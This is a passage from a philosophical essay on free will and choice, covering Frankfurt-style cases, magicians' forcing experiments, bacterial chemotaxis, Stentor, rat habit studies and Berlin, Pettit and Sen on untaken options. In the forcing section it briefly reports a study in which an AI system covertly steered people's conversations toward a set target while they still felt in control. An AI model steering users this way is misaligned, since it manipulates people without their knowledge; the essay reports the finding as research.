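Many philosophers argue that Jones still has an alternative in Frankfurt's example. Black steps in only if he sees a sign that Jones will choose otherwise, so Jones must be able to show that sign. In Fischer's version, Black has put a chip in Jones's brain to prevent him from voting for Romney. A raised left eyebrow means that Jones is going to choose Obama, and a raised right eyebrow means that he is going to choose Romney. Jones's left eyebrow rises and the chip does not intervene, but his right eyebrow could have risen instead.

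Fischer calls such alternatives "flickers of freedom" and thinks they are too slight to help defenders of the principle. They believe people are responsible partly because they could have done otherwise, so the alternative has to be one that could make someone responsible. An involuntary movement of the eyebrow is not something Jones could have done to avoid blame. Fischer therefore requires a relevant alternative to involve at least voluntary behaviour.

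Defenders do better to say that Jones could have avoided deciding *on his own*. If Black had stepped in, the decision would have been Black's work. Frankfurt agrees that whether Jones acted on his own was in a way up to Jones, but says that Jones would have performed the same action either way. Robinson (2019), in *Robust Flickers of Freedom*, argues that a version of the flicker defence can answer the charge that the remaining alternatives are too slight. The defence has some force, since we may be blaming Jones for stealing the car on his own, and not merely for stealing it. Others have tried to construct cases in which Jones can't avoid even that, and defenders dispute whether they succeed.

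If Black waits until Jones has begun to decide against the theft, Jones has already done something that counts in his favour, but he hasn't if Black acts earlier, on a sign such as a movement of Jones's eyebrow. Black can make this flicker of freedom as slight as he likes by stepping in sooner, but then he has to know sooner what Jones will decide.

### How Black could know

Robert Kane, David Widerker and Carl Ginet built an objection on this point. Frankfurt had suggested in a footnote that Jones's face might always twitch before he decides one way and never before he decides the other. They argue that if the twitch guarantees the decision, then something before the decision determined it, and an incompatibilist will not agree that Jones is responsible. If the twitch only makes the decision likely, say 99 times in a hundred, then Jones could still have decided otherwise after it. Neither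 case is a clear example of someone who is responsible but has no alternatives.

In Ginet's version, one condition on what Jones can be responsible for is that he could have prevented the sign. Loutensock, in *Ginet's Argument against Frankfurt Cases*, objects that this assumes what Frankfurt denies, since being able to prevent the sign is itself an alternative. Each side accuses the other of assuming its conclusion.

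Fischer tries to avoid the charge in two steps. He supposes that determinism is true and the eyebrow is a perfect sign, then asks whether, *if* Jones is not responsible, the reason is that Black left him no alternative. This question doesn't require us to agree that Jones is responsible. The answer seems to be no, because Black did nothing. Fischer then argues separately that deterministic causes don't undermine responsibility except by removing alternatives. Widerker and Goetz, in *Fischer against the dilemma defence*, reply that this argument fails. An incompatibilist can certainly resist it, because if determinism had already removed Jones's alternatives, taking Black away would not bring them back. Jones would lack alternatives with or without Black, so comparing the two cases would not show whether alternatives matter.

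Alfred Mele and David Robb took the other course and looked for a case in which nothing determines the agent's own decision in advance. *Rescuing Frankfurt-style cases* (1998) presents an example they designed to escape Widerker's and Kane's objections. A man is deliberating, through a process that is not deterministic, about whether to steal a car. Black has started a second process in the man's brain, which will make him decide to steal the car at exactly noon unless he makes that decision on his own at noon. He does. Black needs no sign of what the man will decide, because the second process doesn't have to predict anything.

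It is hard to say what would have happened if the man's deliberation had been heading for the opposite decision at noon. If the second process had already blocked that decision, his deliberation could no longer have ended in it, and so may not have been undetermined in the way that matters. If the second process had not yet blocked it, the two processes would have conflicted. Mele and Robb need the second process to determine the decision whenever the two conflict, but to have no effect on the man's deliberation when they don't. This is strange, though it doesn't seem impossible.

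David Hunt and Derk Pereboom developed another kind of case, which Fischer finds promising. In these "buffer" cases, the agent must take some earlier step before it can do otherwise, and Black watches for that step. Suppose the lamp-follower at the fork can go against the lamp only if it first stops to sniff, though it may also sniff and still follow the lamp. A device will send it left if it stops. It goes left without stopping. The device did not have to predict the creature's turn, and nothing had to determine that turn. The creature's only alternative was to stop and sniff, which is not the same as going right.

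A defender of the principle can answer that if the creature had stopped at noon, it would not have turned left *at noon*. *Frankfurt cases and the (in)significance of timing* discusses this kind of objection and attributes it to Ginet, among others. The answer is correct, but a thief whose only alternative was to steal the car ten seconds later doesn't seem less guilty than one who could not have delayed.

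Fischer admits that nobody has produced an uncontroversial example of a responsible agent with no alternatives. He calls the debate a dialectical stalemate but thinks we can reasonably extrapolate a little from the examples. If Jones is responsible when all he could have done differently was raise an eyebrow, he would presumably still be responsible if his face were paralysed. *Rescuing PAP from Widerker's Brain-Malfunction Case* reports that Widerker, after defending the principle for years, came to think it probably false. Some philosophers who think freedom is compatible with determinism also oppose the view that freedom needs no alternatives. *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities*, by one such philosopher, argues that Frankfurt's stories should not change the mind of anyone who starts from the common-sense view.

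The argument is more secure for informed choice than for blame. We can see that the lamp guided the creature on the days when the device was idle without deciding whether anyone deserves punishment, and it doesn't matter whether the creature could have twitched.

### When a magician has already picked the card

Magicians can arrange something close to Black's scheme. In "forcing", a magician lets a spectator choose but steers either the choice or its result. Pailhès, Kumari and Kuhn tested one such trick, the equivoque, in three experiments reported in *The Magician's Choice*. Four cards lie face down, and the experimenter wants the participant to end up with a particular one, the target. She asks the participant to touch two cards. If the target is among them, she removes the other two, and if it is not, she removes the touched cards. She then asks the participant to touch one of the remaining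 two, and keeps or removes that card so that the target is always left.

In the first experiment, the 97 participants included in the analysis rated their freedom to touch the cards they wanted at about 80 out of 100, and the effect of their choices on the final card at about 53. None of them worked out the trick. In the second experiment, 50 people went through the trick three times. Their feeling of freedom fell significantly, but their sense of having affected the result did not.

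The third experiment used holiday destinations, and everyone ended up with Paris. Some participants touched Paris in both rounds, so the experimenter only had to remove the places they had not touched. Pailhès and colleagues think that these people probably wanted Paris anyway. These participants are in much the same position as Jones, since they got Paris by their own choice and would have got it whatever they chose. But the experimenter controlled only the result, so they could have touched Sydney, just as Locke's man could have tried the door.

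Another trick, the Position Force, influences the choice itself. The magician lays four cards in a row and asks the spectator to push one forward. In *Subtly encouraging more deliberate decisions*, Pailhès and Kuhn (2020) found that 52 per cent of participants pushed the third card from their left, which is easy to reach, compared with the 25 per cent expected if choices were spread evenly. The participants were unaware of this influence. Unlike Black's scheme, the trick leaves the other cards available, and nearly half the participants chose one of them.

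In the theoretical paper *Forced Yet Free*, Toida (2026) uses these findings to ask why a steered choice can feel like one's own. He sorts forcing tricks by where they intervene. The Position Force changes how likely a choice is, the equivoque changes what the spectator's response means, and other tricks cut the link between an action and its result. Toida argues that each leaves something genuine, such as comparing the cards or reaching for one, and that this supports the feeling of having chosen. He also cites a 2026 study by Wen and colleagues, in which participants reported fairly high agency even though an AI system steered their conversations towards a set target.

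Toida separates three judgments that people easily confuse: "I decided", "I could have chosen something else" and "nobody guided me". A participant who pushes the third card might be right about the first two and wrong about the last. Toida also says the account would fail if equal amounts of steering always reduced the sense of authorship equally, regardless of which trick was used and what it left intact.

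People can also feel equally in control whether or not their action has any effect. In the Criss-Cross force, a spectator cuts the deck anywhere and the magician lays one half across the other. After a short distraction, the magician hands over the card at the join, which is the card that was on top from the start. In *The apparent action causation*, Pailhès and Kuhn (2020) did this with thirty people and gave another thirty the card they had actually cut to. The two groups reported about the same control over the card, and only two people in the forced group saw through the trick. But the cards were face down, so even those whose cut made a difference chose blindly, and the experiment doesn't show whether people can tell an informed choice from a blind one.

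These studies are good evidence that people can feel free when the result is already fixed, so feeling free doesn't show that alternatives were open. This removes one reason to think that freedom needs alternatives, but it doesn't support guidance control either. In the holiday experiment, the experimenter told 44 of the participants at the start that they would get Paris. Eleven of them forgot this, and on average they agreed slightly more strongly that they had chosen Paris than the people who went through the equivoque did. Similarly, if Black had hypnotised Jones, Jones might feel just as free as if he had decided for himself.

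To find out whether a person's own reasons guided a choice, one has to change something that matters to the choice and see whether the person responds. Pailhès and Kuhn came close to this in an experiment with the Position Force. They reminded some participants that they were making a decision, and those participants chose the third card less often than the others did.

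## When a response to a signal is a choice

One can run the same kind of test on a rat or a bacterium, but a response alone doesn't make a choice. A match responds when someone strikes it, and nobody thinks that it chooses to burn. People who disagree about where choice begins usually have one of four requirements in mind:

- Signal dependence: the agent could take more than one action, and a signal affects which one it takes.
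- Variable response: the agent can respond to the same stimulus in different ways.
- Sensitivity to value: if the outcome of an action becomes worse for the agent, the agent does it less, even before it has tried the action again.
- Prior representation: before the agent acts, something inside it stands for each of its options.

A creature can meet some of these requirements without the others. The lamp-follower has only signal dependence. The coin-tosser also has a variable response, since it turns both ways under the same lamp, but its choice is blind. If the food from the fork had made the lamp-follower ill last night, it would still follow the lamp to more of the same food this morning. A choice machine would stay at home, because it compares the results of its actions. Sharov requires only signal dependence, provided the signal is a sign that bears on the agent's goals. McCarthy reserved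 the exercise of free will for machines that represent their options.

### A bacterium and its last few seconds

*Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the gut, finds food by chemotaxis, which means moving towards or away from a chemical. It swims in straight runs of about a second, and between them it tumbles for about a tenth of a second and sets off in a random new direction. As Endres (2026), in *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?*, explains, the cell is too small to compare the concentrations at its two ends reliably, so it compares concentrations over time as it swims. *Importance of Multiple Methylation Sites in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis* and *Quantitative Modeling of Escherichia coli Chemotactic Motion* describe how this works:

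1. An attractant, such as the amino acid aspartate, binds to receptors in the cell's membrane.
2. The bound receptors make an enzyme attached to them, CheA, less active.
3. CheA normally passes phosphate to a small protein called CheY, which drifts to the cell's motors and makes them more likely to start a tumble. When CheA is less active, less of this tumbling signal reaches the motors and the run lasts longer.
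4. Other enzymes slowly add methyl groups to the receptors, which brings CheA back to its usual activity in about ten seconds.

The methyl groups work as a short memory. Their number lags behind the concentration by several seconds, so CheA's activity depends on how the current concentration compares with that a little earlier. In a uniform solution, however rich, the cell goes back to tumbling at its usual rate.

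A cell can climb a gradient even if its upward runs are only slightly longer than its downward ones. Suppose a cell in a narrow tube can swim only up or down the gradient, and that its runs last 1.1 seconds on the way up and 0.9 seconds on the way down. Including tumbles, one run each way takes 2.2 seconds and moves the cell up by the distance it swims in 0.2 seconds, so it climbs at about 9 per cent of its swimming speed. The signal affects only when the cell tumbles, and the direction it takes afterwards is a blind choice.

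That dependence is very weak. In *E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited*, Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2021) tracked swimming cells to measure the concentration changes they meet. They held other cells still, raised and lowered the attractant around them by 10 per cent, and followed CheA activity with fluorescent labels. They calculated that in shallow gradients a cell gets only about 0.01 bit of information a second. A lamp at the fork that was right about 56 times in a hundred would carry that much. To be certain before each tumble whether the concentration is rising, a cell would need about a hundred times as much information.

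Mattingly and colleagues also derived the fastest climb that a given rate of information allows. This limit grows with the square root of the rate. At 0.01 bits a second, a cell can climb at up to about 6 per cent of its swimming speed, and four times as much information would raise the limit to about 12 per cent. The real cells they measured in gradients climbed at about 66 per cent of the limit for the information they had.

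The same group later found that the cells get far less information than physics allows (Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues, 2025, *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules*). Molecules reach the cell by diffusion, at random moments, so even a perfect counter of molecules would be unsure of the concentration. The physicists Howard Berg and Edward Purcell had argued in 1977 that bacteria come close to this limit. But the group found that in very shallow gradients, CheA's activity carried at most about 1.4 per cent of the useful information in the arriving molecules. In the steepest gradient the group considered, where the concentration rises by about half every millimetre, it carried about 10 per cent. Noise inside the cell accounts for most of the loss.

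The 66 per cent and the 1.4 per cent are compatible, because the first is the cell's speed as a share of what its information allows, and the second is its information as a share of what reaches its surface. The later work counts only information about how the concentration is changing now. The 2021 figure included information about earlier changes, which no longer helps the cell climb, so 66 per cent is presumably a low estimate of how well the cell uses the information that does help.

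Berg and Purcell assumed that a cell must judge the direction of each run fairly accurately. In simulations by Mattingly and colleagues, cells still climbed the gradient when the signal-to-noise ratio was about 35 times too low for such accuracy, because many slightly biased runs add up. By their theory, an ideal cell with a hundred times the information would climb ten times as fast. It isn't clear that real cells need the extra information. Endres points to earlier work in which a wide range of noise levels changed the climbing speed by only a few per cent, and *Robust chemotaxis beyond sensing limits* (2026) describes conditions in which input noise does not affect the speed.

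*E. coli* clearly meets the requirement of signal dependence, which sets no minimum number of bits. Whether its response is variable depends on what counts as the same stimulus. Two cells in the same concentration may behave differently because one has just come from a weaker solution and the other from a stronger one. If we count that recent history as part of the stimulus, the only remaining variation is in the random timing of the tumbles, which is no more informed than the coin-tosser's turns.

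Some evidence counts against sensitivity to value in *E. coli*. The attractant in the 2021 experiments was a relative of aspartate that the cells can sense but can't digest, and they moved towards it anyway, much as von Uexküll's ticks drank any fluid at the right temperature. The test isn't quite fair, because the cells had never had any sign that the chemical was useless. As for prior representation, the amount of phosphate on CheY affects how likely a tumble is, but no known part of the pathway represents running and tumbling as two things the cell might do.

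### A cell that runs out of patience, or tosses a coin

*Stentor* is a trumpet-shaped single cell that anchors itself under water and sweeps food into its mouth with beating hairs called cilia. In the early 1900s the American zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings squirted a red powder, carmine, at the mouth of one species, *Stentor roeselii*. The cell bent to one side. When the powder kept coming, it reversed the beat of its cilia, which pushed the particles away. Next it contracted into its tube, and did so again each time it stretched out and met more powder. Finally it broke loose and swam off.

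The order of these responses mattered in a dispute about how to explain the movements of simple organisms. As *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells* recounts, the physiologist Jacques Loeb explained many of these movements as tropisms, reactions to a force such as light or gravity that acts unevenly on the body. A tropism might explain why *Stentor* turns away from a jet of powder, but it doesn't easily explain why the same jet makes the same cell bend at one moment and contract a few minutes later.

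A 1967 attempt to repeat the observations failed, but it used another species, *Stentor coeruleus*, which swims about more. Joseph Dexter, Sudhakaran Prabakaran and Jeremy Gunawardena returned to *S. roeselii* in *A Complex Hierarchy of Avoidance Behaviors in a Single-Cell Eukaryote* (2019), filming the cells and using tiny plastic beads instead of carmine. Individual cells differed a good deal, which Jennings had not discussed, but across the cells the responses tended to follow the order he described: bending, changing the beat of the cilia, contracting and then detaching.

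They also found that the choice between contracting and detaching looked like the toss of a fair coin, made afresh at each squirt. If so, half of the cells will detach at the first squirt, a quarter at the second and an eighth at the third. A cell that has already contracted four times is then no more likely to detach at the next squirt than one that has not contracted at all, though one might expect repeated squirts to make detaching more likely.

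*Stentor* therefore meets the requirement of variable response much more convincingly than *E. coli* does. It also has signal dependence, because the beads set off the sequence and the cell's recent history affects how far it goes. But as far as anyone could tell, no sign guided the last step, so the cell seems to choose blindly between contracting and leaving, though both are informed responses to the beads. The choice may still be sensible, since contracting interrupts feeding, leaving means losing its anchorage, and the cell presumably can't tell whether the beads are about to stop. Kull couldn't easily use the result either, because he denies that a fixed probability provides freedom. And, as with the fruit flies' turns, a fully determined process inside the cell could produce the same pattern.

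*Stentor* could move on from bending to contracting because bending has failed, or simply because it has counted enough squirts. Both would produce the same sequence, but only the first would make the cell sensitive to the results of its actions. *Attempts to retreat from a dead-ended long capillary by backward swimming* notes that other single cells also often try something different after an unsuccessful response.

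One could separate these explanations by testing cells in pairs. Whenever the first cell bends, the beads stop for both cells, so bending works for the first cell, while its partner gets the same beads whatever it does. If the first cell keeps bending in later rounds and its partner moves on to contracting, the result of bending matters, not just the number of squirts. This would show only that a cell learns from results it has experienced, which is less than the sensitivity to value that psychologists test for in rats.

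### Rats and spoiled food

In 1981 the psychologists Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published an experiment that distinguishes acting for an outcome from responding out of habit. Hungry rats pressed a lever to earn one kind of pellet, either sugar or ordinary food, and got the other kind free. The researchers then removed the lever and gave the rats injections that made them ill, some after eating the kind of pellet they had earned and others after eating the free kind. Later the researchers returned the lever, but pressing it no longer produced pellets. The rats that had come to dislike the pellets they used to earn pressed less than the others.

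The last stage had to be without pellets. Otherwise, a rat could have pressed, tasted a pellet, disliked it and pressed less because pressing had just turned out badly. With no pellets, it had to combine two things it had learned separately: that pressing brings this kind of pellet, and that this kind of pellet is now bad. It was also important to give every rat the same illness, since the rats might otherwise have pressed less just because they had been unwell.

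Two hypothetical rats store what they know as numbers. The first has learned only that pressing the lever is worth 10. The second has learned that pressing brings a sugar pellet, and that a sugar pellet is worth 10. Before the illness they press equally often. Afterwards a sugar pellet is worth −5, so the second rat counts pressing as worth −5 and stops. The first rat still counts pressing as worth 10, because it has not pressed since the illness and nothing has changed that number. The rats in the experiment behaved more like the second rat.

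With enough practice, rats come to press a lever for food whether or not they still want the food. In a 1982 study, Adams compared rats that had made 100 rewarded presses with rats that had made 500. Making the food pellets unappealing reduced pressing in the rats with less training but had no clear effect on those with more. Psychologists call pressing that depends on wanting the food goal-directed, and pressing that doesn't a habit. The two look the same until the food loses its appeal, so you can't tell which one you are seeing just because an animal acts skilfully and successfully.

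It is hard to sort whole species into those that choose and those that don't, because the same animal can do both. A rat can press a lever to get a pellet in its first week and out of habit in its third. This change resembles Kull's account of how a choice becomes a code, but it is less final than he supposes. In 2003 Etienne Coutureau and Simon Killcross temporarily inactivated a small part of the frontal cortex in overtrained rats, and the rats' pressing became sensitive to the value of the food again. Evidently the rats had still known that pressing produced food, although that knowledge had stopped guiding their behavior.

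Having another option also seems to delay the change. Yutaka Kosaki and Dickinson reported in 2010 that rats with two actions to choose from, each earning a different food, were still sensitive to value after long training, while rats that had only one action and got the other food free were not. One explanation is that a rat that keeps switching between two foods has to keep track of which action brings which, while a rat with a single lever can stop paying attention. It is less certain that people form habits in the same way. In five experiments that Sanne de Wit and colleagues published in 2018, extra practice never made people's actions insensitive to value.

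The lightly trained rats meet the requirement of sensitivity to value, which is stronger evidence of choice than anything in the bacteria or *Stentor*. But it doesn't establish prior representation. The lever might make the rat think of the pellet, and that thought might cause disgust that keeps the rat from pressing. Such a rat represents one action and its outcome, but perhaps no alternative action.

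### Looking both ways

Rats at a junction in a maze sometimes stop and turn their heads towards one path, then the other, before they go on. Psychologists noticed this in the 1930s, and Edward Tolman called it vicarious trial and error, because the rat seemed to be trying out the paths without walking down them. Rats do it less as a route becomes familiar, about when one would expect habit to take over. But the rat could also be turning its head to get a better look, or simply hesitating between two responses.

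Recordings from the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory and navigation, provide more direct evidence. Many of its cells fire mainly when the rat is in a particular place. By recording enough of these cells, researchers can work out which place the firing represents, which is usually where the rat is. Adam Johnson and David Redish did this in *Neural Ensembles in CA3 Transiently Encode Paths Forward of the Animal at a Decision Point* (2007). When their rats paused at a junction, the represented place moved ahead of the animal, first down one path and then down the other. Because it tended to move forward rather than back the way the rat had come, the rat was probably not just remembering its last few steps.

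In *Constant Sub-second Cycling between Representations of Possible Futures in the Hippocampus* (2020), Kenneth Kay and colleagues found that as rats approached a fork, their hippocampal activity switched between representing the left path and the right path about eight times a second. This happened even while the rats were running, so a rat does not need to stop to represent both paths.

This comes close to the brain evidence that McCarthy would have accepted for his frog with two flies. The two options are also present one after the other, which Kull did not think was enough for a choice in a computer. He could reply that two cycles of 125 milliseconds fit easily inside a present moment of just under a second.

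These recordings satisfy the requirement of prior representation as I have stated it, but a place halfway down the left arm isn't yet a consequence that the rat could like or dislike. McCarthy's frog was supposed to respond to the *taste* of each fly, which is a consequence of catching it. The hippocampus might also alternate steadily at every fork, whether or not the rat uses the alternation to choose. To find out, one could spoil the food at the end of one path and then interrupt the alternation as the rat approaches. If the rat uses the alternation to compare outcomes, interrupting it should make the rat go to the spoiled food more often. An overtrained rat should go there with or without the interruption.

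### Where to draw the line

In *Natural Agency* (2017), the philosopher Fermín Fulda rejects the idea that only thinking things can be agents, because it would mean that bacteria either think or are mere machines. He argues that bacteria adjust to their conditions too well to be machines, but don't respond to reasons in the open-ended way that thinkers do. He proposes that agency is the capacity of a whole organism to respond to affordances, which are the things its surroundings offer or threaten, given its goals. This capacity doesn't require thought, and it comes in degrees.

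Fulda isn't alone in treating bacteria this way. Ball (2023) reports in *Organisms as Agents of Evolution* that some scientists already regard bacteria as making decisions, because their behaviour depends on their internal state as well as their surroundings. That reason is not enough by itself, since a washing machine's behaviour also depends on its internal state. Fulda's case is better because it rests on how the behaviour serves the organism's goals.

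The philosopher Fred Adams (not the psychologist who worked with Dickinson) sets a stricter requirement, though for cognition and not explicitly for choice. In *A Continuum of Intentionality*, Sims describes Adams's 2018 argument that cognition needs states that are about something and have the kind of meaning that concepts have. Someone who feels a room getting warmer is also sensing a rise in the average energy of the air's molecules, since these are the same thing. But they can *think* that the room is getting warmer without thinking about molecules. According to Adams, a bacterium only senses. None of its internal states means something about the outside world that could be true or false, so its behavior is a hardwired response to information.

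Adams and Fulda agree that bacteria don't think, but they disagree about whether everything short of thinking is a hardwired response. A rat that avoids spoiled food without tasting it again is doing something a hardwired response can't do, but it may not need a concept of food in Adams's demanding sense. So there seems to be room for something between a reflex and a thought, as Fulda says, but it doesn't follow that bacteria are capable of it.

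Sims replies to Adams that scientists who study cognition don't limit themselves to concepts. A standard example is a baseball player who catches a high ball by running so that the ball stays steady in their field of view, without working out where it will land. If Adams answers that this isn't cognition, he can no longer cite what cognitive scientists study as support for his view. The reply is good, but it only concerns what the word "cognition" covers, and applying the word to a bacterium doesn't give the bacterium any new abilities.

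Sims also suggests that states can be about things to a greater or lesser degree, depending on how far into the future they allow an organism to prepare. A bacterium would be near the bottom of this scale. The rate at which the concentration changes along its path stays correlated with itself for only about 1.2 seconds, because tumbles and random turning soon change its direction. After four seconds, hardly any correlation is left. A rat that represents the next stretch of two paths may also be looking only a few seconds ahead. But unlike the bacterium, it represents two futures when at most one will happen, and a scale of time doesn't measure that difference.

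In his 2010 book *Origins of Objectivity*, Tyler Burge separates perceiving from merely registering a stimulus, and holds that a perception must be capable of being accurate or inaccurate about the world. According to Sims, Burge doesn't equate accuracy with usefulness for survival. An organism can be wrong about a predator being nearby, for instance, without being harmed by the mistake. Burge speculates that perception in this sense extends as far as spiders and their relatives, which would leave out *E. coli* and *Stentor*. But he doesn't think that an organism must perceive in order to act. In a 2009 paper on primitive agency, he counted the swimming of *Paramecium*, another single cell, as action by the whole organism. His view of agency is therefore closer to Fulda's than to the view that single cells are just machines.

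Much of this dispute is about words, but one part of it can be tested. If bacteria respond to what their surroundings offer them, and not just to a chemical that usually comes with food, they should respond differently when the chemical stops being good for them. Adams and Dickinson's method could be adapted to test this. The experiment would use two attractants that *E. coli* senses with different receptors, such as aspartate and serine. One group of cells would live in a well-stirred flask where pulses of aspartate come with a mild poison and pulses of serine do not. A second group would get the poison with serine instead. Since the flasks have no gradient, no cell could learn that climbing one is harmful. Researchers would then put both groups in gradients of each attractant, without the poison, and compare how fast they climb.

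The test should finish before the cells have divided many times, or the poison might select mutants that ignore the attractant. It should also measure CheA activity, as Mattingly and colleagues did. If CheA no longer responds to aspartate, the cells may just have become less able to sense it. The interesting result would be cells that no longer move towards aspartate even though their CheA still responds to it normally.

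That result would make it hard to keep calling the behaviour hardwired, and would support Fulda's claim that bacteria respond to affordances. If the cells climbed just as fast as before, Fulda could answer that aspartate counts as an affordance because it normally means food for the species, whatever it meant in the flask. That is reasonable as a claim about a species, but a bacterium that responds to an affordance would then behave exactly like one with an inherited response that is usually beneficial, and his middle ground would be hard to tell apart from the machine he rejects.

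I expect the bacteria to fail. Their memory for concentration lasts only seconds, and no known part of the pathway could store a link between aspartate and harm. They do seem able to make larger changes over many generations. *Experimental evolution partially restores functionality of bacterial chemotaxis network* reports that when researchers removed some of the network's components, evolution in the laboratory partly restored chemotaxis. This is learning by the lineage, in Sharov's sense, and it doesn't help an individual cell that meets poisoned aspartate.

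*Paramecium* may be a better candidate. In the mid-twentieth century, Beatrice Gelber reported training it to associate one stimulus with another. Her results were controversial, but *Bioluminescence and Photoreception in Unicellular Organisms* says scientists have recently rehabilitated them. In her best-known experiments, the cells gathered around a wire that had carried edible bacteria, even after she had cleaned it. One could train cells with two distinguishable wires, each carrying a different kind of bacteria, then make one kind harmful in open water and offer both wires clean. If the cells gathered less around the wire that had carried the harmful kind, they would have passed the test that overtrained rats fail.

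Fred Adams could still deny that such a cell had a concept of food, and Burge could deny that it perceived anything. Burge treats constancy as a mark of perception. For example, a sheet of paper looks white in both sun and shade, although very different amounts of light reach the eye. *E. coli* does something slightly similar. Over a wide range of concentrations, it responds to the *proportion* by which the attractant rises. But this only corrects for the background at the cell's surface. To satisfy Burge, an experiment would have to show that a cell treats a distant food source as the same source even when the chemicals reaching it from that source have changed.

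## What an untaken option contributes

A rat at a fork may represent both arms, but it can walk down only one. A hidden wall across the other arm would not change where the rat goes on that run, and if the rat always turns left, a wall across the right arm would never change what it does. It isn't obvious that such a wall takes anything away from the rat.

There are several reasons to think the wall matters, and they don't all apply to the same agents. The wall might make the creature less free. It might change what the creature is doing when it goes left, even if its legs move the same way. Or the right arm might have been worth keeping available for an agent that couldn't tell in advance which arm it would need.

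### Doors that nobody walks through

The historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin pictured a free person as having many open doors of various kinds. *The Meaning and Value of Freedom* explains that being free in what Berlin called the negative sense means having opportunities, whether or not one uses them. On this view, locking a door that someone was never going to use makes them less free, so the wall takes away as much freedom from the left-turner as from the lamp-follower.

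For Berlin, it also matters why an option is unavailable. People who can't get food because of unjust social arrangements are unfree to get it, even if nobody intended that result, whereas victims of a natural disaster are unable to get it but are neither free nor unfree in that respect. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen (1987), in *Freedom of Choice*, also considers a wider, "positive" freedom, which is what a person can actually do or be. Someone who goes hungry because wages are low lacks a positive freedom, even if nobody stopped them from looking for better pay. An option, as an action that an agent is able to take, is closer to this wider notion, since a rockfall removes the option of taking the right arm just as a wall does.

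Thomas Hobbes had held in the seventeenth century that people are free if nothing stops them from doing what they have a will to do. Only the door you push on then has to be open. Berlin came close to this view himself in 1958, but he later rejected it because it would allow a prisoner to become free by giving up the wish to leave. The philosopher Philip Pettit has developed the argument, which runs roughly as follows for a choice between doors A and B:

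1. Suppose that a person is free in this choice as long as the door they prefer is open.
2. Someone has locked B, and the person prefers B. So the person is not free.
3. The person learns to prefer A. The door they prefer is now open, so they have become free.
4. But nobody can become free just by learning to want the only door left open.
5. So the supposition is false, and freedom in this choice requires both doors to be open.

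A Stoic would reject step 4, because the Stoics thought that people who want only what they will get anyway have the freedom most worth having. A prisoner with no wish to leave may well suffer less. But if we call that prisoner free, we need another word to describe a visitor who can go home.

The argument also applies to people who never wanted B and so had nothing to adapt. Suppose two people sit contentedly in identical locked cells. One trained herself to like it there, and the other always liked it. Their doors and their present wishes are the same, so it would be odd if only the second were free.

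Pettit thinks Berlin should have gone further. Suppose both doors are open, but only because a doorkeeper is in a good mood. If open doors were enough for freedom, people could make themselves free by flattering the doorkeeper, which Pettit finds as absurd as becoming free by changing one's wishes. He concludes that freedom requires that nobody else has the power to shut the doors at will. By this standard, Frankfurt's Jones is unfree simply because Black is standing by, whether or not Jones is responsible for the theft.

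Economists have usually taken a view closer to Hobbes's. Suppose a shopper with ten euros can buy bread, rice or fish, and buys the fish. If the bread and rice sell out, the shopper is exactly as well off as before under standard theory, because the value of a set of options is the value of the one the shopper picks. Sen objects to the further inference, which people often draw, that the shopper is also as *free* as before. How much freedom someone has is a separate question from how much it matters to their well-being, so an economist can consistently say that the shopper has lost some freedom and is no worse off.

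According to John Hicks, whom Sen quotes, economists in the tradition of Adam Smith once valued economic freedom mainly for itself and treated its efficiency as a secondary argument for it. The disagreement cuts across political lines. Milton Friedman and the socialist economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner defended free choice largely for what it produces, while Karl Marx thought it valuable in itself.

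Pettit's argument is convincing about how much freedom an agent has. It doesn't show that the left-turner has any reason to mind the wall.

### Fasting and starving

Sen's best-known example gives untaken options a different role. A person who fasts and a person who starves may both eat nothing, but fasting means going without food that one could have eaten. If someone empties the fasting person's kitchen, she still eats nothing, but she is no longer fasting. Having food available is part of what fasting is, rather than a cause of it, much as having a second player is part of what playing chess is.

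Many other acts also depend on having an alternative. People can't turn down jobs they were never offered, or spare enemies who were never in their power. If we describe people's lives only by what they end up with, we miss these differences, so Sen suggests sometimes treating "choosing *x* when *y* was available" as different from just having *x*.

The example is less convincing if the person doesn't know the option is gone. Suppose a woman is fasting for religious reasons and someone locks the kitchen at dawn, but she never tries the door. She goes hungry all day for the same reasons as before, and most people would probably say she kept her fast. Her belief that she could eat seems to matter more here than whether she actually could. But belief isn't always enough. If guards only pretend to have food, a hunger striker who refuses it doesn't put them in quite the same position as one who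 refuses real food.

Informed choice depends on untaken options in the same way, since a wall across the right arm changes the correct description of the lamp-follower's left turn. That description can matter a great deal to the woman who is fasting, because she wants to be keeping a fast and not merely to be hungry, whereas the lamp-follower only wants to eat.

### Not knowing what one will want

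An untaken option can also be useful. Suppose that one arm of a fork leads to seeds and the other to water, and that a creature has to set out before it knows whether it will be hungry or thirsty when it arrives. It will be hungry with probability 0.6 and thirsty with probability 0.4. The outcomes are worth this much to it:

| | Seeds | Water |
|---|---|---|
| If hungry | 10 | 2 |
| If thirsty | 1 | 8 |

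A path that leads only to seeds is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 1 = 6.4 on average, and a path that leads only to water is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4. At a fork, the creature can choose once it knows what it needs, so the fork is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 8 = 9.2. Having the water available adds 2.8 to the value of the seeds-only path, although the creature will choose the seeds on most visits.

The economist David Kreps studied preferences of this kind in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (1979). Economists often assume that a set of options is as good as its best option. If so, combining two sets could never produce something better than both, as it does here. Kreps required only that a set be at least as good as any part of it, and added a condition on when extra options stop helping. He proved that an agent whose preferences meet these requirements behaves *as if*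 it were uncertain about its future tastes.

Unlike freedom in Berlin's sense, this value disappears when the uncertainty does. If the creature is sure to be hungry, the fork and the seed path are both worth 10, and the water adds nothing, though the creature is still free to choose it.

An agent may also be unsure what it will *learn*. If the right arm of the original fork were walled up and food still turned up on either side at random, the lamp-follower would lose 40 meals in a hundred visits. But on a visit when the lamp points left, it would lose nothing if the right arm were closed for that visit alone. With a permanent wall, the coin-tosser and the left-turner would get as many meals as before, and the creature that goes against the lamp would get more.

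A spare option is therefore useful in this way only to an agent that can tell when to take it. If the creature that may be hungry or thirsty can't sense which it is, it does best to go for the seeds every time, and the water is worth nothing to it. So an agent needs options to make an informed choice, and, at least in examples like these, it benefits from having them only if its choice is informed.

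### Counting options

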